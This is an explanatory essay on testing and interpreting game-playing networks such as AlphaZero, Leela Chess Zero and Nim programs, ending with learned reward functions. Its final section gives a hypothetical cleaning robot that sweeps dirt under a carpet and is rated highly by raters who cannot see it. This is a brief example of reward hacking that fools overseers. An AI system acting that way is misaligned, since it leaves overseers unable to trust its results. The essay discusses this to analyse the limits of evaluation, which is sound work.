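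The results are weak so far. A linear probe using all the features distinguished preferred from inferior lines with a precision of 0.58 and a recall of 0.57. Guessing would give about 0.5 for both if the two kinds of line were equally common. With only the $d$ features, which Poupart had designed for this purpose, the probe did slightly worse. One reason may be that Poupart picked the lines with a formula that combines the outputs of Leela's network and ignores visit counts. In test matches, nearly all versions of this formula lost to the policy head alone.

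The hand-picked features that Poupart presents seem to respond to protected pieces and to threats by rooks, which every chess player knows about. Other features respond mostly to a single square or one particular line of play, which looks like memorization. According to Lin and colleagues, related methods have since recovered the locations of pieces and some tactical concepts from other chess networks. These findings are useful checks on the methods, but human players already had the concepts.

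*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* instead measures how much a network's preferred moves change each of Stockfish's concepts on average. If a network gives 80% probability to a quiet move and 20% to capturing a pawn, its expected gain in material is 0.2 pawns. In a position like the one with Qc1, this would show how much material or king attack the network passes up. It would not show what the network's move choices favor instead, unless that is also one of Stockfish's concepts.

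It is also unclear how far these concepts extend beyond ordinary chess. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out that Schut and colleagues analyzed only standard positions. The network it examines plays at an Elo rating of 2,750 without search, but drops to near amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the back-rank pieces and otherwise plays much like normal chess. AlphaZero might do better because it uses search and was trained differently. Testing the concept vectors on Chess960 positions would show whether they capture an idea, such as regrouping across the board, or a set of familiar arrangements.

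Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, score verbal explanations by how well the motifs they describe carry over to new positions. Language models did surprisingly badly when asked directly, often relying on superficial features of the board. Asking the same models to look for properties that appear after one move but not after the other nearly tripled the average score. Schut and colleagues make a similar comparison with vectors. A description of the Qc1 concept that carried over to new positions would be better evidence of understanding than a label attached to the puzzles afterwards.

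### How much is within human grasp

In the preprint, Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's knowledge may go beyond what people know but is "not beyond human grasp". The study supports a narrower claim, that strong players can probably learn to find some of the AlphaZero moves they now miss. It tested only concepts that a weaker network had already learned from a few examples. The grandmasters never saw concepts that the network couldn't learn this way, so their results don't show how common such concepts are. Even among the selected concepts, 5 of 13 showed no improvement.

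The filter's rejection of 97.6% of the vectors also doesn't show that most of AlphaZero's concepts are incomprehensible. Many of the rejected vectors were probably not concepts at all, because some vector fits almost any pair of lines. Others may have applied to only one position. The filter is also an imperfect guide to what people can learn, because the student is an earlier version of the same network. It may learn things that a person couldn't, and a few training examples may not teach it ideas that a person would understand. The grandmasters also had limited time, and might have learned much more with a few months and a copy of AlphaZero to play against.

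An online post about the study, *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, connects it to Collin Burns's argument that finding concepts without human labels should keep working for systems that know more than we do. Burns presents this as an average-case approach to extracting a system's hidden knowledge. An average-case approach can miss rare misjudgements, and this method cannot distinguish a misjudgement from an insight.

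AlphaZero's choices define the correct answer at every stage. Its search picks the better line, its policy head provides the student's training targets, and its move determines whether a grandmaster has solved the puzzle. Suppose someone had applied the same method to KataGo before anyone knew about its mistake with circular groups. A vector representing "this circular group is safe" could separate the lines KataGo chooses from those it rejects. A weaker version of KataGo could learn the same mistake, and the pattern would count as novel if professionals rarely play that way. Professionals who then learned to choose KataGo's moves would score higher on the final test, even though they had learned to play moves that lose the group.

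## Whether the value head alone determines the move

The value head scores nearly every leaf of AlphaZero's search tree, so an inspector looking for AlphaZero's objective will probably start there. But the value head can affect the choice only among moves that the search has visited, and the policy head largely controls which moves those are.

### A good move that the search never tries

Suppose AlphaZero's favored move has a value of 0.2 and receives almost all the visits, while another move would win the game. The winning move starts with a $Q$ of 0, so the search first visits it only when its exploration term makes up the difference. Until then, the value head does not score the position after that move. With AlphaZero's constants, the first visit comes within 800 simulations if the move's prior is above about 0.7%, but takes about 14,000 simulations if the prior is 0.1%.

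Low priors also hide moves deeper in the tree, such as the surprising second move that makes a sacrifice work. Until the search finds that move, the sacrifice looks bad.

How easily the search misses a good move depends on the starting value of $Q$. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* says that in Leela Chess Zero's training searches, an unvisited move at the root starts with the value of a certain win, so in practice the search tries every root move at least once. In matches, Leela uses a lower starting value, so the search can leave a move with a low prior untried.

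### Contradictions between the two heads

No term in AlphaZero's training loss compares the outputs of the policy and value heads with each other. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) tested how well the two heads agree in Tic-Tac-Toe, 4 × 4 Tic-Tac-Toe, and Connect Four. All three games are solved, so the paper could compare the value estimates with the correct values.

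To measure disagreement, they turn the value head into a second policy, which looks one move ahead and prefers moves that lead to highly rated positions:

$$\pi_v(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{v(s_a)}}{\sum_b e^{v(s_b)}}$$

Here $s_a$ is the position after move $a$, and we take $v$ from the viewpoint of the player choosing the move. The policy-value misalignment is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between AlphaZero's usual move probabilities, $\pi_p$, and this second policy:

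$$D = \sum_a \pi_p(a\mid s)\,\ln\frac{\pi_p(a\mid s)}{\pi_v(a\mid s)}$$

It is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical. For example, suppose a player has one winning move and three losing moves, and $\pi_p$ puts all its weight on the winning move.

| Value head's estimates | Weight of the winning move in $\pi_v$ | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| All four correct | 71% | 0.34 |
| The same for every move | 25% | 1.39 |
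| Wins and losses reversed | 4% | 3.14 |

The first row shows a weakness of the measure. Because $v$ lies between −1 and +1, $\pi_v$ can favor a win over a loss by a factor of at most $e^2$, or about 7.4. Even a flawless value head therefore counts as misaligned with a confident policy. Grupen and colleagues also trained a version of AlphaZero from random starting positions. Its value head made almost no large errors in Tic-Tac-Toe but was still highly misaligned with the policy. They conclude that accuracy and alignment are different properties, though the formula may explain part of the misalignment.

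Grupen and colleagues also compared AlphaZero's value estimates directly with the correct values, which doesn't depend on the formula. In ordinary Tic-Tac-Toe, AlphaZero soon played perfectly against a perfect opponent. But when they checked its value estimates for every legal position, they found many that confidently predicted a loss in a won position, or a win in a lost one. The errors were largest for positions AlphaZero had rarely or never visited in training. In some positions, the policy head chose a winning move while the value head predicted a loss.

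The value head's estimates are also inconsistent. Rotating or mirroring a Tic-Tac-Toe board can change the estimate, even though it doesn't change who is winning.

Search hides both faults. Tic-Tac-Toe games are so short that even a search with 25 simulations can often reach the end, where the rules determine the score. A wrong estimate for the current position also doesn't affect the move chosen there, because the search compares only the positions that follow.

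Grupen and colleagues reduced the faults with two changes to training, which they call VISA-VIS. On some self-play moves, the program chooses according to $\pi_v$ instead of the search's visit counts. This presumably leads it into positions that the value head overrates, so that training can correct those estimates. For each position it stores, the program also stores the rotated, mirrored or color-reversed version whose value estimate differs most from the original's. In ordinary Tic-Tac-Toe, these changes halved the misalignment and cut the share of positions with a squared value error above 3 to 0.6%, about a seventh of AlphaZero's.

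For the two larger games, they looked for positions that AlphaZero evaluates badly. They had it play 100,000 games against itself, always making the move its search rated lowest, and collected the endgame positions with a squared value error above 1. This yielded 10,241 positions in 4 × 4 Tic-Tac-Toe and 52,768 in Connect Four.

| On these positions | Misalignment, AlphaZero | Misalignment, VISA-VIS | Squared value error, AlphaZero | Squared value error, VISA-VIS |
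|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 Tic-Tac-Toe | 1.41 | 0.33 (76% lower) | 2.63 | 1.20 (55% lower) |
| Connect Four | 0.98 | 0.43 (56.5% lower) | 2.36 | 1.29 (45% lower) |

These reductions are large, but even the improved value heads do worse here than one that always output 0, which would have a squared error of at most 1. The comparison also favors VISA-VIS, because AlphaZero got these positions wrong and any other network would probably do somewhat better on them. This is less of a concern in 4 × 4 Tic-Tac-Toe, where three separately trained AlphaZero networks got the positions wrong.

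*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), which covers the same method, adds that the VISA-VIS policy head plays much better without search than AlphaZero's does, though still not perfectly. AlphaZero's good results in these games therefore depend partly on search correcting errors in both heads. Predictions of AlphaZero's moves based on the value head's estimates one move ahead could easily be wrong in positions where it plays correctly.

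### Look-ahead within a single evaluation

A policy head could in principle consist of habits, such as "recapture" or "check the king". Byrnes doubted that a network with a planner attached would learn a search of its own. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) that Leela's network looks ahead in some positions within a single evaluation, without tree search.

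The network Jenner and colleagues studied is a transformer with 15 layers that keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. Its attention heads pass information between squares. Leela's developers had trained it on searches by an earlier model. Jenner and colleagues used 22,500 puzzles that this network solves but a weaker one doesn't. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. A network that computes this sequence has to represent the rook's move to h4 before it outputs the knight move.

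To test for this, they made a small change to the board that makes a different move best and ran the network on the changed board. They then copied the activations for one square from that run into a run on the original board. In layer 10, the activations for the square where the player's next piece will land (h4 in the example) were unusually important. Replacing them reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the changed square and the target square of the first move, the next most sensitive square had an average effect of only 0.55.

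They also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, removing this connection, one of about 1.5 million numbers in the network's attention patterns, had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18%. A simple probe could predict where the player's next move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained network.

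The interventions make this evidence stronger than a probe alone would, but it covers only difficult tactical positions. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The results are weaker in the other puzzles, so the network may have learned a method that works mainly for sacrifices. Jenner and colleagues also did not test whether the network searches, by which they mean comparing several lines of play.

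Diogo Cruz tested this in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. He found that disturbing the squares involved in one line often makes the network choose the other. He also found signs of look-ahead up to the seventh ply, which is the player's fourth move, although probes recover that move with low accuracy. Probes can partly read the opponent's replies, but those replies have little measurable direct effect, which is odd for a method that is supposed to weigh them. The network's internal processing also differed considerably between types of position.

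So some of Leela's look-ahead is learned and isn't described in its tree search code. Neither study identifies how the network evaluates the lines it considers. The value and policy heads read the same final activations, but whatever makes the network prefer one internal line to another operates before either head produces an output. Jenner and colleagues suggest that networks like Leela could serve as test cases for the risks of learned optimization.

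### Right moves that later layers drop

Elias Sandmann, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek found that Leela's policy network often doesn't play the right move even when it has looked ahead and found it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, they took the activations after each layer, removed the contributions of all later layers, and fed the result to the policy head. This shows which move the network would favor if it stopped at that layer. These policies get stronger with depth. In a tournament without search, the one from the second-to-last layer had an Elo rating of 1,670, and the full network had 2,268.

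Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which the right move ranks first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. They included only puzzles in which the full network gives each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves have been played. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network replaces it with a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check.

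A layer could also arrive at the right move by luck, since each puzzle gives the network many chances. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the tests for look-ahead on forgotten puzzles and found the same pattern as in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. By their criterion, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles they tested. Among puzzles where it was present and the right move was still first at the second-to-last layer, cutting the connection in layer 12 removed the move from first place in 29.9% of cases, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the other connections in the same attention head. The look-ahead clearly contributes, but the test proves it necessary for only a minority of the solutions. Sandmann and colleagues regard this share as a lower bound, because the information can also travel by other routes.

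They suspected that the network drops these moves because it prefers safe play. On positions from ordinary computer games, earlier layers favor attacking moves, while later layers increasingly favor moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. To test whether this preference matters, they computed a direction in the activations that makes the full network give more weight to the opponent's threats, then shifted the activations in the opposite direction.

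When they did this at the second-to-last layer, the network's success rate on a general set of 10,000 puzzles rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. It newly solved 519 puzzles but no longer solved 129 others. With the same setting, it also recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that had not been used to choose that setting. Pushing in random directions helped much less.

This is good evidence that a preference related to safety influences the policy, but weaker evidence that the preference had suppressed a calculated solution in each recovered puzzle. The same push solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it probably works partly by making the network more aggressive, which helps in puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether the safety concepts work only because they correlate with captures, checks and sacrifices, and found that three of the four helped more than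 this correlation predicts.

The preference helps in most positions but does harm in a particular kind of position. In solved puzzles, the median probability of the right move rises from 46.9% at the second-to-last layer to 79.5% in the full network. In forgotten puzzles, it falls from 26.2% to 15.9%.

The training target is not the problem either. Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles to see what the policy head would have learned from them. On average, 93.1% of the visits went to the right move. These positions probably never came up in training, but if they had, training would have pushed the policy towards the solution. A preference for safe moves would be one of the correlates of success that Turner expects systems to learn, though here it is in the policy head.

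### How much search restores the move

The main findings of Sandmann and colleagues concern Leela's policy network without search. Leela normally searches, and enough search restores the right move in nearly all forgotten puzzles. The researchers tested the engine with policies from the final layer and the second-to-last layer, using the same value head. With a single node, which is roughly one simulation, the engine plays the policy's first choice.

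| Nodes per move | Solved with the final layer's policy | Solved with the second-to-last layer's policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

Because the value head is the same in both columns, the gap between them comes from the policy. With 8 nodes, changing the policy affects whether the engine solves the puzzle in more than a fifth of cases, but with 2,048 nodes it makes little difference.

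The training search missed the solution in 49 puzzles, though Stockfish confirms that the solution wins in all of them. In most of these, the value head rates the position after the right move as losing, so the search soon stops exploring that move. In those cases the policy head is not the main obstacle, and a better prior might not make the search choose the move.

### Better judgement in the value head, or a preference elsewhere

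One explanation for these results is that the value head evaluates moves more accurately than the policy, and search lets its estimates override the policy. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head gives a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the policy's preferred move. On this view, an inspector is right to focus on the value head, because its estimates decide the move once the search is long enough.

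But the comparison favors the value head, because it scores the position after the sacrifice, while the policy head evaluates the sacrifice before it is played. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the value head on the position before the sacrifice, it missed the win too. On average it gave the player a 21.6% chance of winning, 42.1% of drawing and 36.3% of losing, which is −0.15 on AlphaZero's scale. After the right move, the chance of winning rose to 75.6%.

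The two heads are fairly consistent with each other. If we weight the value head's estimates after every legal move by the policy head's probabilities, the average chance of winning is 23.0%, close to the value head's direct estimate of 21.6%. Its estimate for a forgotten puzzle therefore seems to reflect the chance that the network will miss the winning move. But the value head is trained to predict the results of games played with search, and the search used in training finds the right move in 99.4% of these puzzles, so 21.6% is probably much too low as a prediction of those results.

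The other explanation is that a learned preference for safe play influences the move from outside the value head. The results for short searches support this, as does the effect of pushing the activations away from safety. However, Sandmann and colleagues changed activations that feed both heads and measured the effect only on the policy, so the preference may also lower the value head's estimates of positions that call for a sacrifice. Examining the value head might then reveal part of the preference, but only if someone tested the positions before the sacrifice as well as those after it.

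The first explanation predicts Leela's move at the root of a long search very well, but it does less well for plans that depend on a sacrifice several moves later. A 2,048-node search visits most positions below the root only a few times, and with 8 nodes Leela missed the solution in almost half of the forgotten puzzles. If the search reaches such a puzzle four moves ahead, it may score the position close to the value head's −0.15 and avoid it, even though Leela would probably find the winning sacrifice if the game reached that position.

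## Checking a value head against known answers

Stockfish and the puzzles' solutions had already established who wins in the forgotten puzzles, so we can say that Leela's value head misjudged them. Some games and endgames have exact answers for every position, and a tester can compare a program with those answers without knowing what its network represents.

### Leela against perfect endgame play

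Endgame tablebases list the result under perfect play for chess positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used them to test Leela Chess Zero on endgames with three and four pieces. Haque (2021), in a master's thesis of the same title, added a random sample from a five-piece endgame, king, queen and rook against king and queen. Every test position offered moves that lead to different results, so a mistake was always possible. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, but not if it only delayed a win.

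| Simulations per move | Three pieces | Four pieces | Five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy head alone) | 93 | 2,306 | 18,573 |
| 400 | 0 | 35 | 857 |
| 800 | 0 | 12 | 516 |
| 1,600 | 0 | 4 | 278 |

The numbers are mistakes per million positions. Search removes nearly all of them, but Leela also needs a well-trained network. On the four-piece positions, an early network saved after 60 updates made more mistakes with 1,600 simulations (79,991) than the strong network made without search (47,581).

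With 1,600 simulations, the error rate in the five-piece endgame is about 65 times the four-piece rate. Haque chose the five-piece endgame partly because it is difficult, so an extra piece doesn't always raise the error rate this much. Still, nobody can extrapolate from these endgames to a middlegame with 25 pieces.

These tests measure the quality of moves, and Haque and colleagues leave the accuracy of the value head to future work. A value head that gave +0.2 to every won position and 0 to every drawn one would be wrong by 0.8 on every win, but the search could still play perfectly with it. In one position from their case studies, a rook is checking White's king and White has a pawn one step from promotion. Two king moves win and a third only draws. The value head gives +0.91 after the drawing move, and +0.85 and +0.39 after the winning ones. Leela ranks the drawing move first until it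 has run about 12,000 simulations.

In another position, where each side has a king and a pawn, the value head's estimates are +0.11 after the winning pawn move and +0.15 after a king move that draws. The winning line is long, and the estimate rises above +0.99 only after both pawns have become queens. The search begins to reach those positions after about 2,200 simulations, and Leela plays the winning move from 2,700 on.

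More search can also make the choice worse for a while. In a five-piece position, Leela picks a winning move for the first 36 simulations, then switches to drawing moves and doesn't return to a winning one until after 80,187 simulations. A test at 30 simulations would therefore miss the mistake Leela makes at 400, 800 and 1,600.

Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, repeated the comparison with a newer version of Leela and a different selection of endgames. Without search, the newer version made mistakes in 1.32% of won positions and 1.07% of drawn ones. In the simplest endgame in both studies, king and queen against king, the earlier strong network had made no mistakes, while the newer version made 173 in 18,081 won positions. They say they used the same Elo rating of 2,850 for Leela and Stockfish, which may partly explain the difference. Whatever the cause,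 a good result for one set of parameters can't be assumed to hold for the next version.

### A sample without mistakes

Haque and colleagues could test every distinct position in their four-piece endgames. For larger sets, a tester has to sample, and the earlier bound of 3 in a million, at 95% confidence, follows from a short calculation. If a program makes mistakes in a share $p$ of positions, the chance of finding none in $n$ random positions is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ for which this chance is still at least 5% is

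$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. A sample of 100,000 positions without a mistake therefore gives a bound of about 3 in 100,000.

With 1,600 simulations, Leela made 89 mistakes in 20.6 million four-piece positions. A random sample of 100,000 positions would contain 0.43 of these mistakes on average, and about 65% of such samples would contain none. A tester who found none would correctly conclude that the error rate is below 3 in 100,000. But an opponent with a tablebase and a copy of Leela could still list all 89 positions and aim for one.

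The bound also holds only for positions sampled in the same way. Without search, the strong network makes mistakes in 0.23% of all four-piece positions, but in 2% of the drawn positions with king and queen against king and rook. Draws make up only 3.4% of that endgame, so they barely affect an overall average. Haque also found that the policy head did worst at distances from mate that few positions share, even when the mate was close. An opponent who prefers unusual positions could therefore face a player much weaker than it is on average, as KataGo's attackers did.

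Composed puzzles are another source of unusual positions. *Chess AI* (2021) gives one with a forced checkmate that Leela did not find in 60 million nodes. It used 92.5% of them on a capture and 7.4% on a knight check that its policy head rated lower. The mating line includes a sacrifice by a side already behind in material, so the sacrifice looks bad until the search has found the whole mate.

For most of chess, there are no known answers to compare a sample with, because no human or computer knows what perfect play is in openings and middlegames (slides from a talk at the University of Alberta, 2024). A tester can still look for contradictions. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) describes such tests for Leela. For example, if a player has only one legal move, the values of the positions before and after it must be equal but opposite in sign. Mirrored positions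 must have the same value if no castling rights remain. The tests use 400,000 positions from a database of games and 200,000 artificial positions without pawns, which allow more kinds of reflection and rotation. Each evaluation comes from a 400-node search, so the tests cover the whole program, not just the value head.

If two estimates should be equal but differ by 0.6, at least one of them is wrong by 0.3 or more, and the tester learns this without knowing the right value. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because a program that wrongly judges an endangered ring of stones equally safe on the left and right sides of the board still passes the mirror test.

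### Nim and the parity rule

In Nim, a tester can find the exact value of any position with very little computation. Players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To evaluate a position, we write the heap sizes in binary and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses against perfect play; otherwise, that player can win.

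| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Two of the counts are odd, so the player to move can win. Removing the whole heap of nine leaves counts of 0, 2, 2 and 4, which are all even, so the opponent is in a losing position.

Neural networks have trouble learning parity (whether a count is odd or even) from examples. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, explain that partial information about a Nim position is useless for evaluating it. Someone who sees most of a chessboard can make a decent guess about who is winning, but when a small part of a Nim position is hidden, the visible part can have no correlation with the result. A network's evaluations don't improve until it gets the whole calculation right.

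Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps and compared its value head with the rule.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Simulations per move | Positions where the value head picks the right winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | Just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | About 50% |

With seven heaps, the value head does no better than chance. Yet the training loss fell in all three games. The program's rating against its own earlier versions also rose, although with seven heaps it levelled off after about 420 training rounds. Developers of a chess program watch the same two measures, and here neither would have been enough to detect that the value head could not tell winning positions from losing ones.

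In one position, with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the last heap. The policy head gives 97.4% to taking eight. The value head correctly scores the position after taking eight as lost, at −0.99, but the program still fails to find the winning move in more than four million simulations. According to the published visit shares, the winning move got one visit in the first 64 simulations and about nine in four million. If the value head had given it a good score on that first visit, the search would have returned to it quickly, because the alternatives were scored as lost. So the value head apparently scored the winning move wrongly too.

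Zhou and Riis ran two controls on the five-heap game that bear on how much of this is due to parity. In the first, they replaced the network with lookup tables, which store a separate entry for each position and so don't have to generalise. The policy table was about twice as accurate as the policy head, which supports their explanation. But the value table was only about 80% accurate, no better than the value head, so this control does not show that parity held the value head back with five heaps. In the second, each player could take counters only from their own heaps, and the program learned to play optimally within ten training rounds. That game doesn't involve parity, but it is also far easier in other ways, since the best move is always to take one counter.

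Zhou and Riis don't claim that AlphaZero's method cannot master Nim. They used a small network that reads the heaps one after another, and they note that a network designed to ignore the order of the heaps might do better. *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (2024) proves a limit for agents that see only the current position and have a fixed amount of time to compute. It also develops three ways around this limit, including showing the agent recent positions. This helps because, after a player leaves the opponent a lost position, the opponent changes only one heap. The player can then work out which columns are now odd from that heap's old and new sizes, without adding up all the heaps again.

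In practice the shortcut may not be enough. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* reports that showing the network several recent positions in Chomp, a game in which players take bites from a rectangular bar of chocolate, did not by itself close the gap to perfect play. Adding correct moves from an exact solver to the training worked much better, but this requires already having the answers. With those moves, the program matched the solver throughout its games on a 10 × 11 board. It also improved on a 9 × 10 board and in Connect Four, but still made mistakes.

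A program can also win at Nim without being able to evaluate its positions. Zhou and Riis give the example of one heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one. The starting player should take both counters from the first heap. After that, every move removes one heap, so the players have no real choices left and the starting player takes the last counter. A program that has memorised this opening beats everyone from the starting position, although its value head may be useless in a position with 57 heaps left. Zhou and Riis call such a program a champion, and reserve "expert" for one that plays correctly in every legal position. Match results can confirm only that a program is a champion.

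### Proofs about the network and proofs about the answer

For a finite set of positions, testing all of them amounts to a proof. Formal verification tries to get the same certainty without running every case, by deriving limits on a network's output from its parameters. Consider a network with two inputs $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1:

$$h_1 = \max(0, a-b) \qquad h_2 = \max(0, b-a) \qquad v = h_1 + h_2$$

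If both inputs are 0 or 1, $v$ is their parity. Suppose we want to prove that $v$ never exceeds 1. A quick method tracks the range of each number. Both $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie between 0 and 1, so $v$ is at most 2, which is true but too weak to prove the claim. Splitting the problem into cases gives a sharper bound. If $a$ is at least $b$, then $h_2$ is 0 and $v = a - b$, which is at most 1. The other case works the same way, so the claim holds for all inputs.

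Each unit of this kind can double the number of cases. With 300 units there could be $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, though good methods rule out most of them early. In 2017, researchers at Stanford proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks of about this size. Later tools handle much larger image classifiers, but usually prove only that tiny changes to a particular image don't change its classification. AlphaZero's torso produces more than 300,000 activations, counting only the outputs of its 20 blocks. Chess also has no equivalent of a tiny change, because moving one pawn by one square can turn a win into a loss.

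Even with unlimited computing power, someone would have to write down what the proof should establish. For Nim, the parity rule states which positions are won. For the value head of a chess program, the natural requirement is that every won position gets a positive estimate, but nobody has a formula for "won" that avoids searching to the end of the game. We could state and perhaps prove simpler properties, such as equal estimates for mirrored positions, but a value head could have all of them and still be wrong about who is winning.

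Another approach is to check each answer instead of the network that helped find it. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) presents AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to Nature Asia (2025), AlphaProof trained on 80 million statements automatically translated into Lean. Together with a geometry program, it solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal.

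If a system like this misjudges which line of reasoning is promising, it wastes time and may miss a proof. The mistake cannot get a false proof accepted, because the checker does not use that judgment. AlphaZero has a similar safeguard when its search finds a forced checkmate. But unlike a mathematical system, which can stop without an answer, AlphaZero has to move in every position, usually with only an estimate to go on.

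The proof checker must also be given the right statement. If a translation turns "for every number" into "for some number", the checker will accept a correct proof of a much weaker claim. The checker can't detect this mistake, so people have to read the statement and compare it with what they meant. Reading one statement is far less work than interpreting a network.

### Rewards learned from human judgements

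For many tasks, nobody can state the goal as precisely as a theorem or the rule for checkmate, so engineers train a network on human judgements and use its output as the reward. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) applied saliency methods, which measure how strongly each part of the input affects the output, to such networks. They found that the learned rewards often relied on incidental features of the training environment, and that the saliency methods often highlighted irrelevant changes in the reward.

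A change in the reward can be irrelevant. Suppose a robot has to get from the hall to the kitchen, and one route goes through a storeroom.

| Step | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Hall to storeroom | 0 | +5 |
| Storeroom to kitchen | +1 | −4 |
| Total | +1 | +1 |

Reward B seems to describe a robot that likes storerooms and hates leaving them. But the robot loses the 5 points again on its way out, so both rewards rank all routes to the kitchen in the same order. More generally, we can choose any function $\Phi$ of the state and replace the reward $R$ with

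$$R'(s,s') = R(s,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

and, under mild conditions, the best behavior stays the same. In the example, $\gamma$ is 1 and $\Phi$ is 5 in the storeroom and 0 elsewhere. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, therefore convert a learned reward into a simpler equivalent one before they visualise it, and report that the result is often much easier to understand. AlphaZero's value head doesn't have this freedom in positions like those from training, because its training target fixes a win at +1 and a loss at −1.

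A simpler reward function is easier to read, but a reader still needs to know what it should reward. Suppose people rate videos of a cleaning robot and a network learns to predict their ratings. If the network agrees with the raters on all 100,000 new videos, then by the earlier bound it disagrees with them on fewer than about 3 in 100,000 videos of this kind. But the network may have learned to reward shiny floors. Shiny floors were clean in the videos, so the test can't show whether the network rewards shine or cleanliness. Saliency methods might reveal that it relies on shine, which would be an advance over the test.

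The raters may also have been wrong. If they couldn't see the dirt that the robot swept under the carpet, they rated the robot highly, and a network that copies this error matches their ratings perfectly. More videos rated in the same way would tighten the bound on disagreement between the network and the raters, but they wouldn't correct the error. To correct it, someone has to look under the carpet, or at least decide that the dirt there matters.

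In Nim, we can use the parity rule to see immediately that the value head for seven heaps fails, but not what it computes instead. A complete list of its errors would help us avoid those positions, but we would still need to interpret the network to predict its estimates for eight heaps.

In chess, a tester also has to decide which answer counts as correct. Leela's value head scored the position after the drawing king move at +0.91, while the tablebase value is 0. But the value head learns from self-play results, so +0.91 may be an accurate forecast if Leela's opponent in those games usually fails to hold such draws. A tester can look up the tablebase value and estimate the average self-play result by playing a few hundred games from the position. The designers of the cleaning robot can collect more ratings, but they have no table of correct values for what they wanted.
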